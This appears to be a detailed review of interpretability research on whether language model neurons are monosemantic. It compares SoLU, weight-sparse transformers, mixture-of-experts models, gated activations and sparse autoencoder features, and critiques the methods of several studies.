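In Elhage and colleagues' models, changing model size by 5% changed the loss by roughly 0.01. At that rate, a penalty equivalent to shrinking the model by 30 to 50% is a loss increase of about 0.07 to 0.14. The ordinary benefit of normalization would then account for only about a tenth to a quarter of the recovery.

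This comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and models. Normalization may also help SoLU models more than ordinary ones, since SoLU makes the overall size of the activations vary much more from token to token. A better test would compare the loss of an ordinary model with that of the 16-layer model that had normalization but not SoLU. If normalization improved the loss only slightly, general training benefits would be a less convincing explanation. The paper's text gives the share of interpretable neurons in the normalization-only model but not its loss.

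The recovery is therefore weak, circumstantial evidence for superposition. The unrelated activations of the "left/right" neuron strengthen the case somewhat, because they suggest that features get through normalization in a spread-out form. But the experiment can't show how much of the lost performance came from preventing superposition and how much from weakening clean features that were active together.

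### Later tests in other networks

Normalization doesn't always restore performance. In 2025, Hollard and colleagues added SoLU followed by layer normalization to small image networks, mostly trained on CIFAR-10. The effect depended heavily on the design:

| Network design | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 | Nearly 50% |
| The same kind of block, with layer normalization instead of batch normalization | 17% |
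| ConvNeXt, with ReLU and batch normalization | 6% |
| MobileNeXt, with layer normalization | 4% |
| ConvNeXt | About 1% |

Their own measurements cast doubt on their conclusion that the networks that lost the most accuracy depend on interference between features. In MobileNetV3, features were mostly close to perpendicular without SoLU and overlapped more with it. If the original network had relied on overlapping features, we'd expect more overlap without SoLU than with it.

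In the language models, SoLU replaced the activation function of the MLP neurons. The image experiment instead applied it to each block's output, just before the network added that output to the running total. Some designs may cope badly with competition at that point for reasons unrelated to superposition. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the neurons became less polysemantic.

SoLU and GeLU language models may represent different information even when they perform equally well. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) joined the early layers of one small model to the later layers of another, training only a linear map between them. In models with three and four layers, joining early SoLU layers to later GeLU layers gave a higher loss than the reverse at every layer they tried.

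Difficulty training the linear map probably doesn't explain this, because the SoLU model did better than the GeLU model when they joined two halves of the same model as a check. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of the hidden layers.

If so, SoLU may have made some neurons cleaner by leaving features out as well as by hiding them. A linear map can magnify a weak feature, so small activations alone shouldn't have caused the higher loss. But the loss might also be higher because later GeLU layers need information in a form that SoLU layers don't provide, even if the SoLU layers represent as many features. The models had only 9.4 million and 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues caution that the result may not hold in much larger ones.

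## Have later architectures made neurons cleaner?

Transformers whose weights are mostly zero probably have cleaner neurons, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Mixture-of-experts models take little computation to run because they use only part of each layer for any given token. They may also have cleaner neurons, though the main evidence comes from a test that favours them. It's unclear whether the gated activation functions in most current open models make any difference.

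SoLU made some neurons look cleaner partly by pushing other features into weak activations. A later design could also make neurons look cleaner by moving features somewhere researchers don't look, or by leaving them out.

### Why sparse activations aren't enough

Other activation functions besides SoLU also seemed to help. Bills and colleagues trained models with several, including a sparse one, and OpenAI reports that changing the function improved explanation scores. Its summary omits the size of the improvement and the effect on performance. Higher scores would also be weak evidence of cleaner neurons, because when Huang and colleagues intervened on neurons in GPT-2 XL, even those with the most confident explanations had little or no causal effect on the concepts they supposedly represented.

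In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) describe training models with the greatest possible sparsity, in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a feature can't be spread over several neurons. They had expected the models to perform badly but have clean neurons, yet individual neurons were still polysemantic.

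They blame the way language models are trained. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, so a model does well if it narrows down the possibilities. Suppose a model has a single neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The text always contains exactly one of four equally common features, and each feature determines the next token:

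| Neuron fires on | Tokens still possible if it fires | Tokens still possible if it doesn't | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | A, B, C, D | ln 4 ≈ 1.39 |
| A | A | B, C, D | ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82 |
| A and B | A, B | C, D | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |

The polysemantic neuron gives more information on average. It always halves the number of possible tokens, while the clean neuron identifies the token a quarter of the time and otherwise narrows the possibilities only a little.

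The difference is much larger if there are many more features than neurons. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common features and 1,000 neurons, exactly one of which fires at a time. If 999 neurons detect one feature each and the last fires for everything else, the loss is about 8.2, not far below the 9.2 of a model with no neurons. If every neuron fires for ten features, the loss is ln 10, or about 2.3.

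Training on squared error doesn't create the same pressure. In the example with four features, the squared error is 1/2 whether the neuron fires on A alone or on both A and B. Toy networks are often trained on squared error, so a clean solution in a toy network doesn't show that a language model would learn one.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that no change of architecture will produce a fully monosemantic language model. Their example supports a weaker claim, because it assumes that the features are equally common and that there are fewer neurons than features. If feature A occurred half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, the clean neuron would have a lower loss than the polysemantic one (0.55 compared with 0.61). With a neuron for every feature, the model could reach zero loss using only clean neurons. Limiting how many neurons fire doesn't help much if the layer has too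 few.

*Sparse Transformer* (2026) trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a language model layer that had 8,192 neurons and a limit on how many could be active. The copy was close, with a normalized squared error of 0.078 (0 would be perfect). This fits the idea that ordinary layers are compressed versions of much wider, sparser ones, although a close copy doesn't by itself show how many features each of its neurons mixes.

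### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Jermyn and colleagues tried removing connections from wide toy networks at random, but this hurt performance too much to be worthwhile. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead selected connections during training. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network to be nonzero.

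Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many neurons.

The models were similar in design to GPT-2 and learned from Python code. To measure how tangled they were, Gao and colleagues:

1. Wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark.
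2. Searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do each task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads or writes one coordinate of the residual stream. They fixed every other node at its average activation.
3. Counted the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes, and took the geometric mean over the tasks.

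These circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task, so the model depended on them.

This test is less likely than the ratings of SoLU neurons to miss a feature hidden in weak activations. Fixing those activations at their averages would have raised the loss, so the search would have had to restore them.

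But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons. The circuit for quotation marks uses two neurons, one that detects an opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then carries this information to the end of the string. The two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only nine, so the other 32 could serve unrelated purposes. When Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on ordinary code, only some were exactly monosemantic. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models.

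*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) provides some further support. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained one at a time, a far larger fraction than in dense models such as Pythia-70M. Weights with a clear purpose are easier to find if the neurons at both ends are clean, but this evidence is indirect because the study evaluated weights, not neurons.

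### Widening a sparse model

Gao and colleagues found that making weights sparser in a model of fixed size produced smaller circuits but a higher loss. When they widened the model and kept the number of nonzero weights the same, circuit size and loss both improved.

One reason may be that each neuron has fewer connections. If 1,000 neurons share 20,000 nonzero weights, they average 20 each, but 4,000 neurons would average only five. Widening an ordinary layer doesn't have this effect, because every new neuron comes with a full set of weights. So the result doesn't show that neurons in ordinary models get cleaner as the models get wider.

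Greater width also didn't remove the main obstacle, which is the amount of computation sparse models need. Processors are fastest when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up those blocks. Gao and colleagues say their models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. They have struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect models like these ever to match the most capable ones.

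The benefit may also shrink as a model improves, since training on more data lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers suggest that the remaining polysemanticity might disappear at widths in the millions instead of the thousands, or that a little superposition might always be worth having.

A sparse model could still help researchers understand a dense one. In preliminary experiments, Gao and colleagues took a trained dense model and trained a sparse model to match its computations, along with maps that translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This approach avoids the loss of capability but does not change the dense model's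 own neurons.

### Mixtures of experts in toy models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router picks a few experts for each token, and the others do nothing. Developers use this design because it gives a model many more parameters without much more computation per token.

It could also reduce polysemanticity, since two features that always go to different experts can't interfere. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

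| Experts | Dimensions per expert | Experts active at once | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dense) | 20 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

Superposition was highest in the dense model and decreased with each row down the table. But the dense model also had the lowest loss at every level of feature sparsity. The mixture-of-experts models reduced superposition partly by representing fewer features, although their loss came closer to the dense model's as the number of experts grew.

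Chaudhari and colleagues argue that the share of experts active is what matters. This experiment can't show that, because the share is almost the same in all three mixtures. There may also be a problem with how they measured superposition. They count features per dimension as

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert^2}{m}$$

where $k$ is the number of active experts, $m$ is the number of dimensions per expert, and $\lVert W^e\rVert^2$ roughly counts the features in expert $e$. They describe $p_e$ as the expert's average routing weight, and these weights add up to 1. The sum is then already an average over experts, so dividing by $k$ makes the result five times too small for the model with 20 experts. If they calculated it this way, some of the trend among the mixtures is an artifact. The difference between the dense model and the one with four experts would be unaffected, because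 $k$ is 1 for both.

Chaudhari and colleagues call a model "more monosemantic" when it has less superposition, and they point out that its features may still not line up with neurons. Even by this definition, the experts weren't very clean. In 100 models with ten experts of ten dimensions each, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no monosemantic feature, and another 387 had just one.

### Mixtures of experts in real language models

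*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) compared six mixture-of-experts language models with six dense ones. It used sparse probing to look for 58 features, including parts of speech, elements of code and parts of mathematical formulas. For each feature, it reported the best F1 from any layer, or from any expert in any layer.

In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often almost as good as 64, while single neurons in the dense models did much worse. OLMoE, a mixture with about 1 billion active parameters and 7 billion in total, clearly beat OLMo-7B, a dense model with a similar total number of parameters. Mixtral, which uses a quarter of its experts for each token, did worse than mixtures that use a smaller share, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B. Herbst and colleagues conclude that neurons become cleaner as the share of experts used for each token falls.

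However, the mixtures had advantages in the search. These figures follow from the sizes of the models and the 5,000 tokens per feature, of which a quarter were for testing:

| Model | Share active | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons | Test tokens for each, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | 100% | 32 | 0.35 million | 1,250 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 3.7 million | 313 |
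| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1.0 million | 156 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 | 4.7 million | 78 |

As the active share falls, there are more experts to choose from and fewer test tokens per expert. Both changes make it more likely that the best score is partly luck. OLMoE also has three times as many neurons as OLMo-7B, so matching their total parameters didn't give the two models equal chances of containing a good detector.

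The router may also inflate the scores. Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens the router sent to it, which makes sense because its neurons do nothing on the others. But they describe balancing the tokens with and without a feature only before this filtering, so the tokens that reach an expert may be unbalanced. If 90% of them are nouns, a probe that ignores the neurons and always answers "noun" has an F1 of 0.95, compared with 0.67 on a balanced sample. Choosing the best expert for each feature would tend to favor such cases.

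The detection task is also easier for a neuron in an expert than for one in a dense layer. A noun detector in a dense layer has to respond to every noun, while one in an expert has to respond only to the nouns that reach that expert. If the router sends nouns to 20 experts, the feature may need 20 neurons, each with a nearly perfect score. That could still make individual neurons easier to understand, but the feature would be split among them.

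It's reasonable to expect some real benefit, because a neuron that sees only certain kinds of token has fewer unrelated features to respond to, and mixture-of-experts models have many more neurons for the same amount of computation. Unlike weight sparsity, the design doesn't require developers to give up performance. But it's uncertain how large the benefit is and how it depends on the active share. A fairer test would balance the tokens after routing, or judge random neurons from both kinds of model on everything that activates them. Herbst and colleagues couldn't test the largest mixtures, such as DeepSeek-V3, and they don't claim that experts are entirely monosemantic.

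### Gated activations

The neurons in most current open models, including the experts in most mixtures, differ from those in GPT-2 and Pythia in another way. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) explains that each has two sets of input weights instead of one. With SwiGLU, which *Prox* (2026) calls the most widely adopted gated function, a neuron's activation is

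$$\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(t) = t \cdot \text{sigmoid}(t)$$

where $x$ is the normalized residual stream vector. The first factor acts as a gate. If $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is 4 and $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is 2, the activation is about 7.9. If the gate's input is −4 instead, the activation is only about −0.14.

Developers adopted these functions because they improved performance, as *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) recounts, and not to make neurons cleaner. There are reasons to think the functions could make neurons either cleaner or less clean.

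A gate could help neurons specialize. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) describes synthetic data in which each input belongs to one of several clusters, and each cluster has its own rule for predicting the answer. Neurons specialized in particular clusters, and networks with gated activations needed fewer examples to learn the task than those with ReLU or GeLU. Perhaps the gate can detect the cluster while the factor it multiplies applies the rule. But learning from fewer examples doesn't prove that the neurons were cleaner.

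However, a gated neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. If $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ were −2 in the first example, the activation would be about −7.9. One neuron could therefore represent two unrelated features with opposite signs, which a ReLU neuron can't do. A researcher who looked only at the highest activations would miss one of them.

Gated neurons can still be useful for tracing what a model does. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses SwiGLU, accounted for nearly all of the model's behaviour on a subject-verb agreement test. The paper didn't compare Llama with an otherwise identical model without gates, so we can't credit the result to gating.

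Gating hasn't eliminated polysemanticity. Liu and colleagues counted between two and six meanings per neuron in three models, all of which use gated activations. Herbst and colleagues found that single neurons were poor detectors in six dense models, five of which use gated activations.

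## What do these trends mean for analysing the largest models neuron by neuron?

Describing one neuron at a time probably won't explain the largest models completely. Those models have millions of neurons, and the ones that recur across models and seem to become more monosemantic make up a shrinking share as models grow. But neurons may still be good enough for the narrower job of working out how a model arrived at a particular answer. Work published in 2026 suggests that a few hundred neurons can account for some simple behaviours, and that these neurons needn't be monosemantic.

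### How neurons compared with autoencoder features

Much of the case against neurons comes from a comparison with the features that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) learn. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They trained an SAE to rewrite the neurons' activations as combinations of 4,096 features. One of the researchers then rated 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation of each one and gave it up to 14 points:

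- 3 for his confidence in the interpretation
- 5 for how well the activating tokens fitted it
- 3 for how well it fitted the tokens that the neuron or feature makes more likely
- 3 for how specific it was

He looked at text from across the whole range of activation, not just the strongest examples, and scored 412 parts of that range separately. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so he couldn't guess what the typical neuron represented. In *Softmax Linear Units*, evaluators accepted about 35% of the neurons in an ordinary one-layer model, but they judged them by their strongest activations.

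Features also did better than neurons in automated tests. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote an explanation of each neuron or feature, then used it to predict which tokens the neuron or feature promotes. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance. Claude also predicted the activations of features more accurately than those of neurons.

The test of predicted activations has a flaw, however. When Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the transformer's weights and trained an SAE on the result, the median feature scored higher than the trained model's. Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, which made them easy to explain, but such features reveal little about what a model has learned. The human ratings and the test of promoted tokens didn't have this problem, so the features' advantage over neurons seems real.

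Someone who looked only at neurons would miss a feature that fires mainly on Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. The neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of other non-English languages. The feature is spread over many neurons, including 27 with a weight of at least 0.1. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who repeated the work on another one-layer model, found that only 4% of features corresponded well to a single neuron and another 4% to between two and ten.

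Still, a model with one layer and 512 neurons is an extreme case. Everything its MLP layer detects shares those 512 neurons, while a large model has thousands in each of many layers. The ratings are good evidence that neurons can be hopeless to interpret one at a time, but weak evidence of how large the gap is in bigger models.

### Counting the neurons

The number of neurons is the number of layers multiplied by the width of each. For two of Meta's Llama 3.1 models, the published dimensions give:

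| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons | Time to inspect them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 14,336 | 458,752 | 8 years |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 53,248 | 6,709,248 | 112 years |

The last column is based on two minutes per neuron, the most time evaluators spent in *Softmax Linear Units*, and a 2,000-hour working year. The larger model has about 50 times as many parameters but only 15 times as many neurons. Mixture-of-experts models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, have more neurons for their size.

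The largest models have too many neurons to inspect by hand, but that isn't a reason to use SAEs instead, because SAEs usually have more features than the model has neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had about 34 million features for that one point in the network. About 65% of them never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves roughly 12 million that did.

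### What an SAE leaves out

An SAE only approximates the activations it rewrites. If $x$ is the original vector and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's version, then

$$x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the error. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so the error could contain up to 35%. In the one-layer model, replacing the activations with the SAE's version lost 21% of the benefit that the MLP layer provides.

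Anyone who wants to trace how a model produces an answer must either drop the error, and so no longer study the original model, or keep it and include in their explanation a vector that nobody can interpret.

The features can also fail to fire on examples that fit their descriptions. The Arabic feature doesn't fire on some instances of the prefix "al-" (the equivalent of "the"), where a second Arabic feature fires instead. In the worst cases, known as feature absorption, a general feature doesn't fire on particular examples because a more specific feature represents them instead. The general feature's description then seems right but fails on examples that are hard to predict.

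Neurons don't have an error term, because they are the model's own variables. They also need no training beyond the model's own, so a researcher can look at the same neurons at every stage of training. Doing this with SAEs would require additional training.

### A neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement

In ordinary transformers, researchers had generally found that the circuit for a task was much smaller when made of SAE features than of neurons. In 2026, Arora and colleagues argued that much of this gap came from testing the wrong neurons.

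Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP output, the vector $W_{\text{out}}m$ that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream. No nonlinearity acts on these coordinates individually, so they aren't a privileged basis. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons' activations, $m$.

They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should prefer "have" to "has". The score is the difference between the model's logits (the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens) for the right and wrong verbs. For each of four sentence patterns, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it:

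1. Estimate how much each neuron contributes to the score.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions, and fix all the others at their average activations.
3. Measure how much of the model's preference for the right verb remains.

The result of the last step is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{d(C) - d(\varnothing)}{d(M) - d(\varnothing)}$$

Here $d(C)$ is the average score with only the circuit working normally, $d(M)$ is the score of the whole model, and $d(\varnothing)$ is the score with everything fixed at its average. If these are 3.7, 4 and 1, the faithfulness is (3.7 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also did the reverse, fixing the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. If the circuit includes everything that matters, the preference should disappear.

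Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs, but somewhat larger than those made of SAE features. The remaining gap came from the first step, estimating each neuron's effect on the score. The usual method, integrated gradients, gradually changes a neuron's activation from its value on one sentence (with a singular subject, say) to its value on the other (with a plural one), and averages the effect on the score along the way. This takes several passes through the network, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models.

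Arora and colleagues switched to RelP, which needs only one backward pass. For a given sentence, RelP treats each nonlinearity as multiplication by a fixed number, which makes most of the network linear. Gated neurons are the exception because they multiply two quantities, $a$ and $b$, that both depend on the input. Multiplying the input by the gradient would give $2ab$ instead of $ab$, so RelP halves the gradient for these neurons.

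With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, about as few as with SAE features. The researchers counted a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of different neurons may be lower. Even 200 is less than 0.05% of the model's neurons. Gemma 2 models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters gave similar results, including the hundredfold difference between neurons and MLP outputs.

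The comparison may even have favoured SAEs, because their circuits could include the error term as a node. So a circuit could look small even if one of its nodes contained everything the SAE did not reconstruct.

But subject-verb agreement is an easy case. The sentences follow templates, and the circuit only has to carry whether the subject is singular or plural. If the average activations come from similar sentences, they preserve whatever those sentences have in common, so the circuit doesn't need to include the neurons that represent it. A circuit for writing an essay or fixing a bug could be far larger.

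A small set of neurons can also have too many connections for anyone to read in a diagram. When the researchers started with 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep roughly 100,000 to hold faithfulness above 80%.

### From Dallas to Austin

The second test was a two-step question, "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had traced how one of their models answers it, using cross-layer transcoders. These are similar to SAEs but imitate what MLP layers compute instead of reconstructing activations. The researchers found that the model first identifies Texas and then its capital.

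Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions. These formed six groups, which they called "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4 to see whether the answer changed as expected. It did for every group except "state". For example, suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states.

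On most of 50 similar questions, changing the activation of a single neuron was enough to switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This is hard to explain if individual neurons are meaningless.

However, the explanation leaves out 234 neurons, or 91% of the circuit. The researchers chose the 23 it covers because their descriptions made sense. They had also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every circuit, reasoning that neurons which are always active are little help in understanding a particular task.

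### One role in a task, several in all text

Some neurons in these circuits are clearly not dedicated to their role in the task. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons has to do with words ending in "un". In the subject-verb circuit, one neuron activates negatively on plural subjects in English and positively on what seem to be Spanish and Portuguese verbs meaning "can".

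A circuit can be small even if its neurons are polysemantic, because most of a neuron's triggers are absent from any particular prompt. Suppose a neuron responds to 20 unrelated things, including Dallas, and each occurs once in 10,000 tokens. In a ten-token question about Dallas, the chance that any of the other 19 appears is about 2%. The neuron therefore responds only to Dallas in almost every such question, although Dallas accounts for only 5% of its activity in ordinary text.

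The small circuits don't conflict with the evidence that most neurons are polysemantic, because the 2023 ratings measured whether a neuron makes sense across all text, while faithfulness measures whether a few neurons are enough for one task.

Knowing a neuron's role in a task is less useful for monitoring a model or permanently suppressing the neuron, because both depend heavily on what the neuron does in other text. If someone used the neuron in the example to detect mentions of Dallas, 95% of the alarms would be false. Permanently suppressing it would also interfere with 19 other things.

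As in weight-sparse transformers, though, circuits are less likely than ratings of strong activations to miss features that are hidden in weak ones.

### Describing neurons that have several meanings

If neurons usually have one role at a time, describing each role separately makes sense. Liu and colleagues' NeuronScope system does this, so a researcher could pick the description that fits the prompt.

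Describing every meaning of every neuron in a whole model would be a lot of work. Liu and colleagues found about five meanings per neuron in the four layers they tested. At that rate, Llama 3.1 8B would have about 2.3 million meanings. They acknowledge that the method may cost too much to use on very large models or on every neuron.

Descriptions that take less work to produce already cover every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In 2024, Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, generated up to 20 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best predicted the neuron's activations. They described strong positive and strong negative activations separately, which matters because the two can have unrelated meanings in gated neurons. Arora and colleagues used these descriptions to interpret their circuits.

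*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes neurons by what they do on a chosen set of prompts instead of over all text. The system calculates which earlier tokens caused each neuron to fire and which possible next tokens the neuron made more or less likely. It groups neurons with similar causes and effects, and language models describe each group. Other descriptions often rely on the text immediately around the token where a neuron fires. But in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the previous eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

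The researchers compared the system's descriptions with human ones on eight groups of neurons from the state-capital task. They scored each description by how well it predicted the group's causes or effects:

| | Human descriptions | Automated descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| What activates the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| What the group makes more or less likely | 0.65 | 0.81 |

This is encouraging, although the system could try several descriptions and keep the best-scoring one. The groups are also fairly loose. On a measure of separation where 1 is perfect and 0 means the groups overlap, 64 groups scored 0.19 and 16 scored 0.07.

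The same approach found groups of neurons that contribute to harmful medical advice when a user tricks the model into giving it, and changing those neurons' activations affected the model's answers. This example is closer to what safety researchers need than the question about Dallas. But they would have to know which prompts to study, and a description based on those prompts doesn't cover what the neurons do on other prompts.

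### How far the evidence reaches

The comparison between neurons and SAE features covers models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues repeat their automated analyses on Qwen3 32B, which has less than a tenth of the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B. It's unclear whether circuits stay this small in much larger models, which could use more neurons for the same task or have a few better ones.

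Laboratories that could test this on their own largest models have mostly published work on units other than neurons. Anthropic used SAE features in 2024 and cross-layer transcoders in 2025. OpenAI used neurons as units in the weight-sparse transformers of Gao and colleagues, but these are small models trained to be interpretable. This published work doesn't establish which units the laboratories rely on internally in 2026.

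Outsiders can't check either, because tracing a neuron circuit requires a model's weights and activations, which companies don't release for closed models. Published studies can also omit basic facts. For safety and competitive reasons, Templeton and colleagues left the units off some of their graphs and didn't disclose the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, so outsiders can't count its neurons, let alone estimate what share of them are clean. Templeton and colleagues also compared their SAE features with neurons, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison or test whether RelP would narrow the gap, as it did in Llama.

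### Does architecture matter more than size?

If design matters more than size, a large model might be easier to analyse than a small one with a different design. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this is true of attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that determine which earlier tokens to take information from. The study does not cover neurons.

It compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, with sizes from 160 million to 7 billion parameters. In Pythia, each attention head calculates its own keys and values, which determine what the head can detect in other tokens and what it copies from them. Qwen2.5 uses grouped query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values.

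Venkatesh tested the models on three tasks. They had to work out who receives a gift in a sentence with two names, continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, and recall facts. For each task, Venkatesh removed heads, starting with the most important, until 80% of the model's performance was gone:

| | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads removed, names | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
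| Heads removed, repeated sequences | 22 | 6 | 28 | 6 |
| Heads removed, facts | 50 | 1 | 93 | 1 |
| Sets of keys and values in the model | 384 | 56 | 1,024 | 112 |

(The facts are ones that every model in the same family knew.)

The Qwen2.5 circuits look much smaller, and model size makes little difference within that family. But removing one head is a different operation in the two families. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, six heads share each set of keys and values, so removing a set disrupts all six.

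The last row of the table, calculated from the models' dimensions, allows a fairer comparison. For the task with names, Venkatesh had to remove 1 of 56 sets in Qwen2.5-1.5B (1.8%) but only 2 of 384 in Pythia-1.4B (0.5%), so Pythia's circuit is smaller by this measure. For repeated sequences, Qwen2.5's advantage could also disappear, depending on how many of the six removed heads shared a set. Only the circuit for facts is clearly more concentrated in Qwen2.5. This is the same problem as with the French neurons in Pythia.

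It's also doubtful that the Qwen2.5 results locate a circuit. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head was in the first layer for both names and facts. Damaging that layer might ruin the input to every later layer, so performance could drop even if the head isn't part of a circuit for either task. Venkatesh checked that removing random heads in middle layers did no harm, but a better check would be whether removing the first-layer head also damages performance on unrelated text.

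Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods, so the study can't show that grouped query attention caused the difference. The study does give some evidence that a model's family matters more than its size, at least up to 7 billion parameters. Findings on neurons also differ between families, as in the early layers of OPT and GPT-2. Results from a small model may therefore be a poor guide to a large one from a different family, even if the effect of size within each family is well understood.
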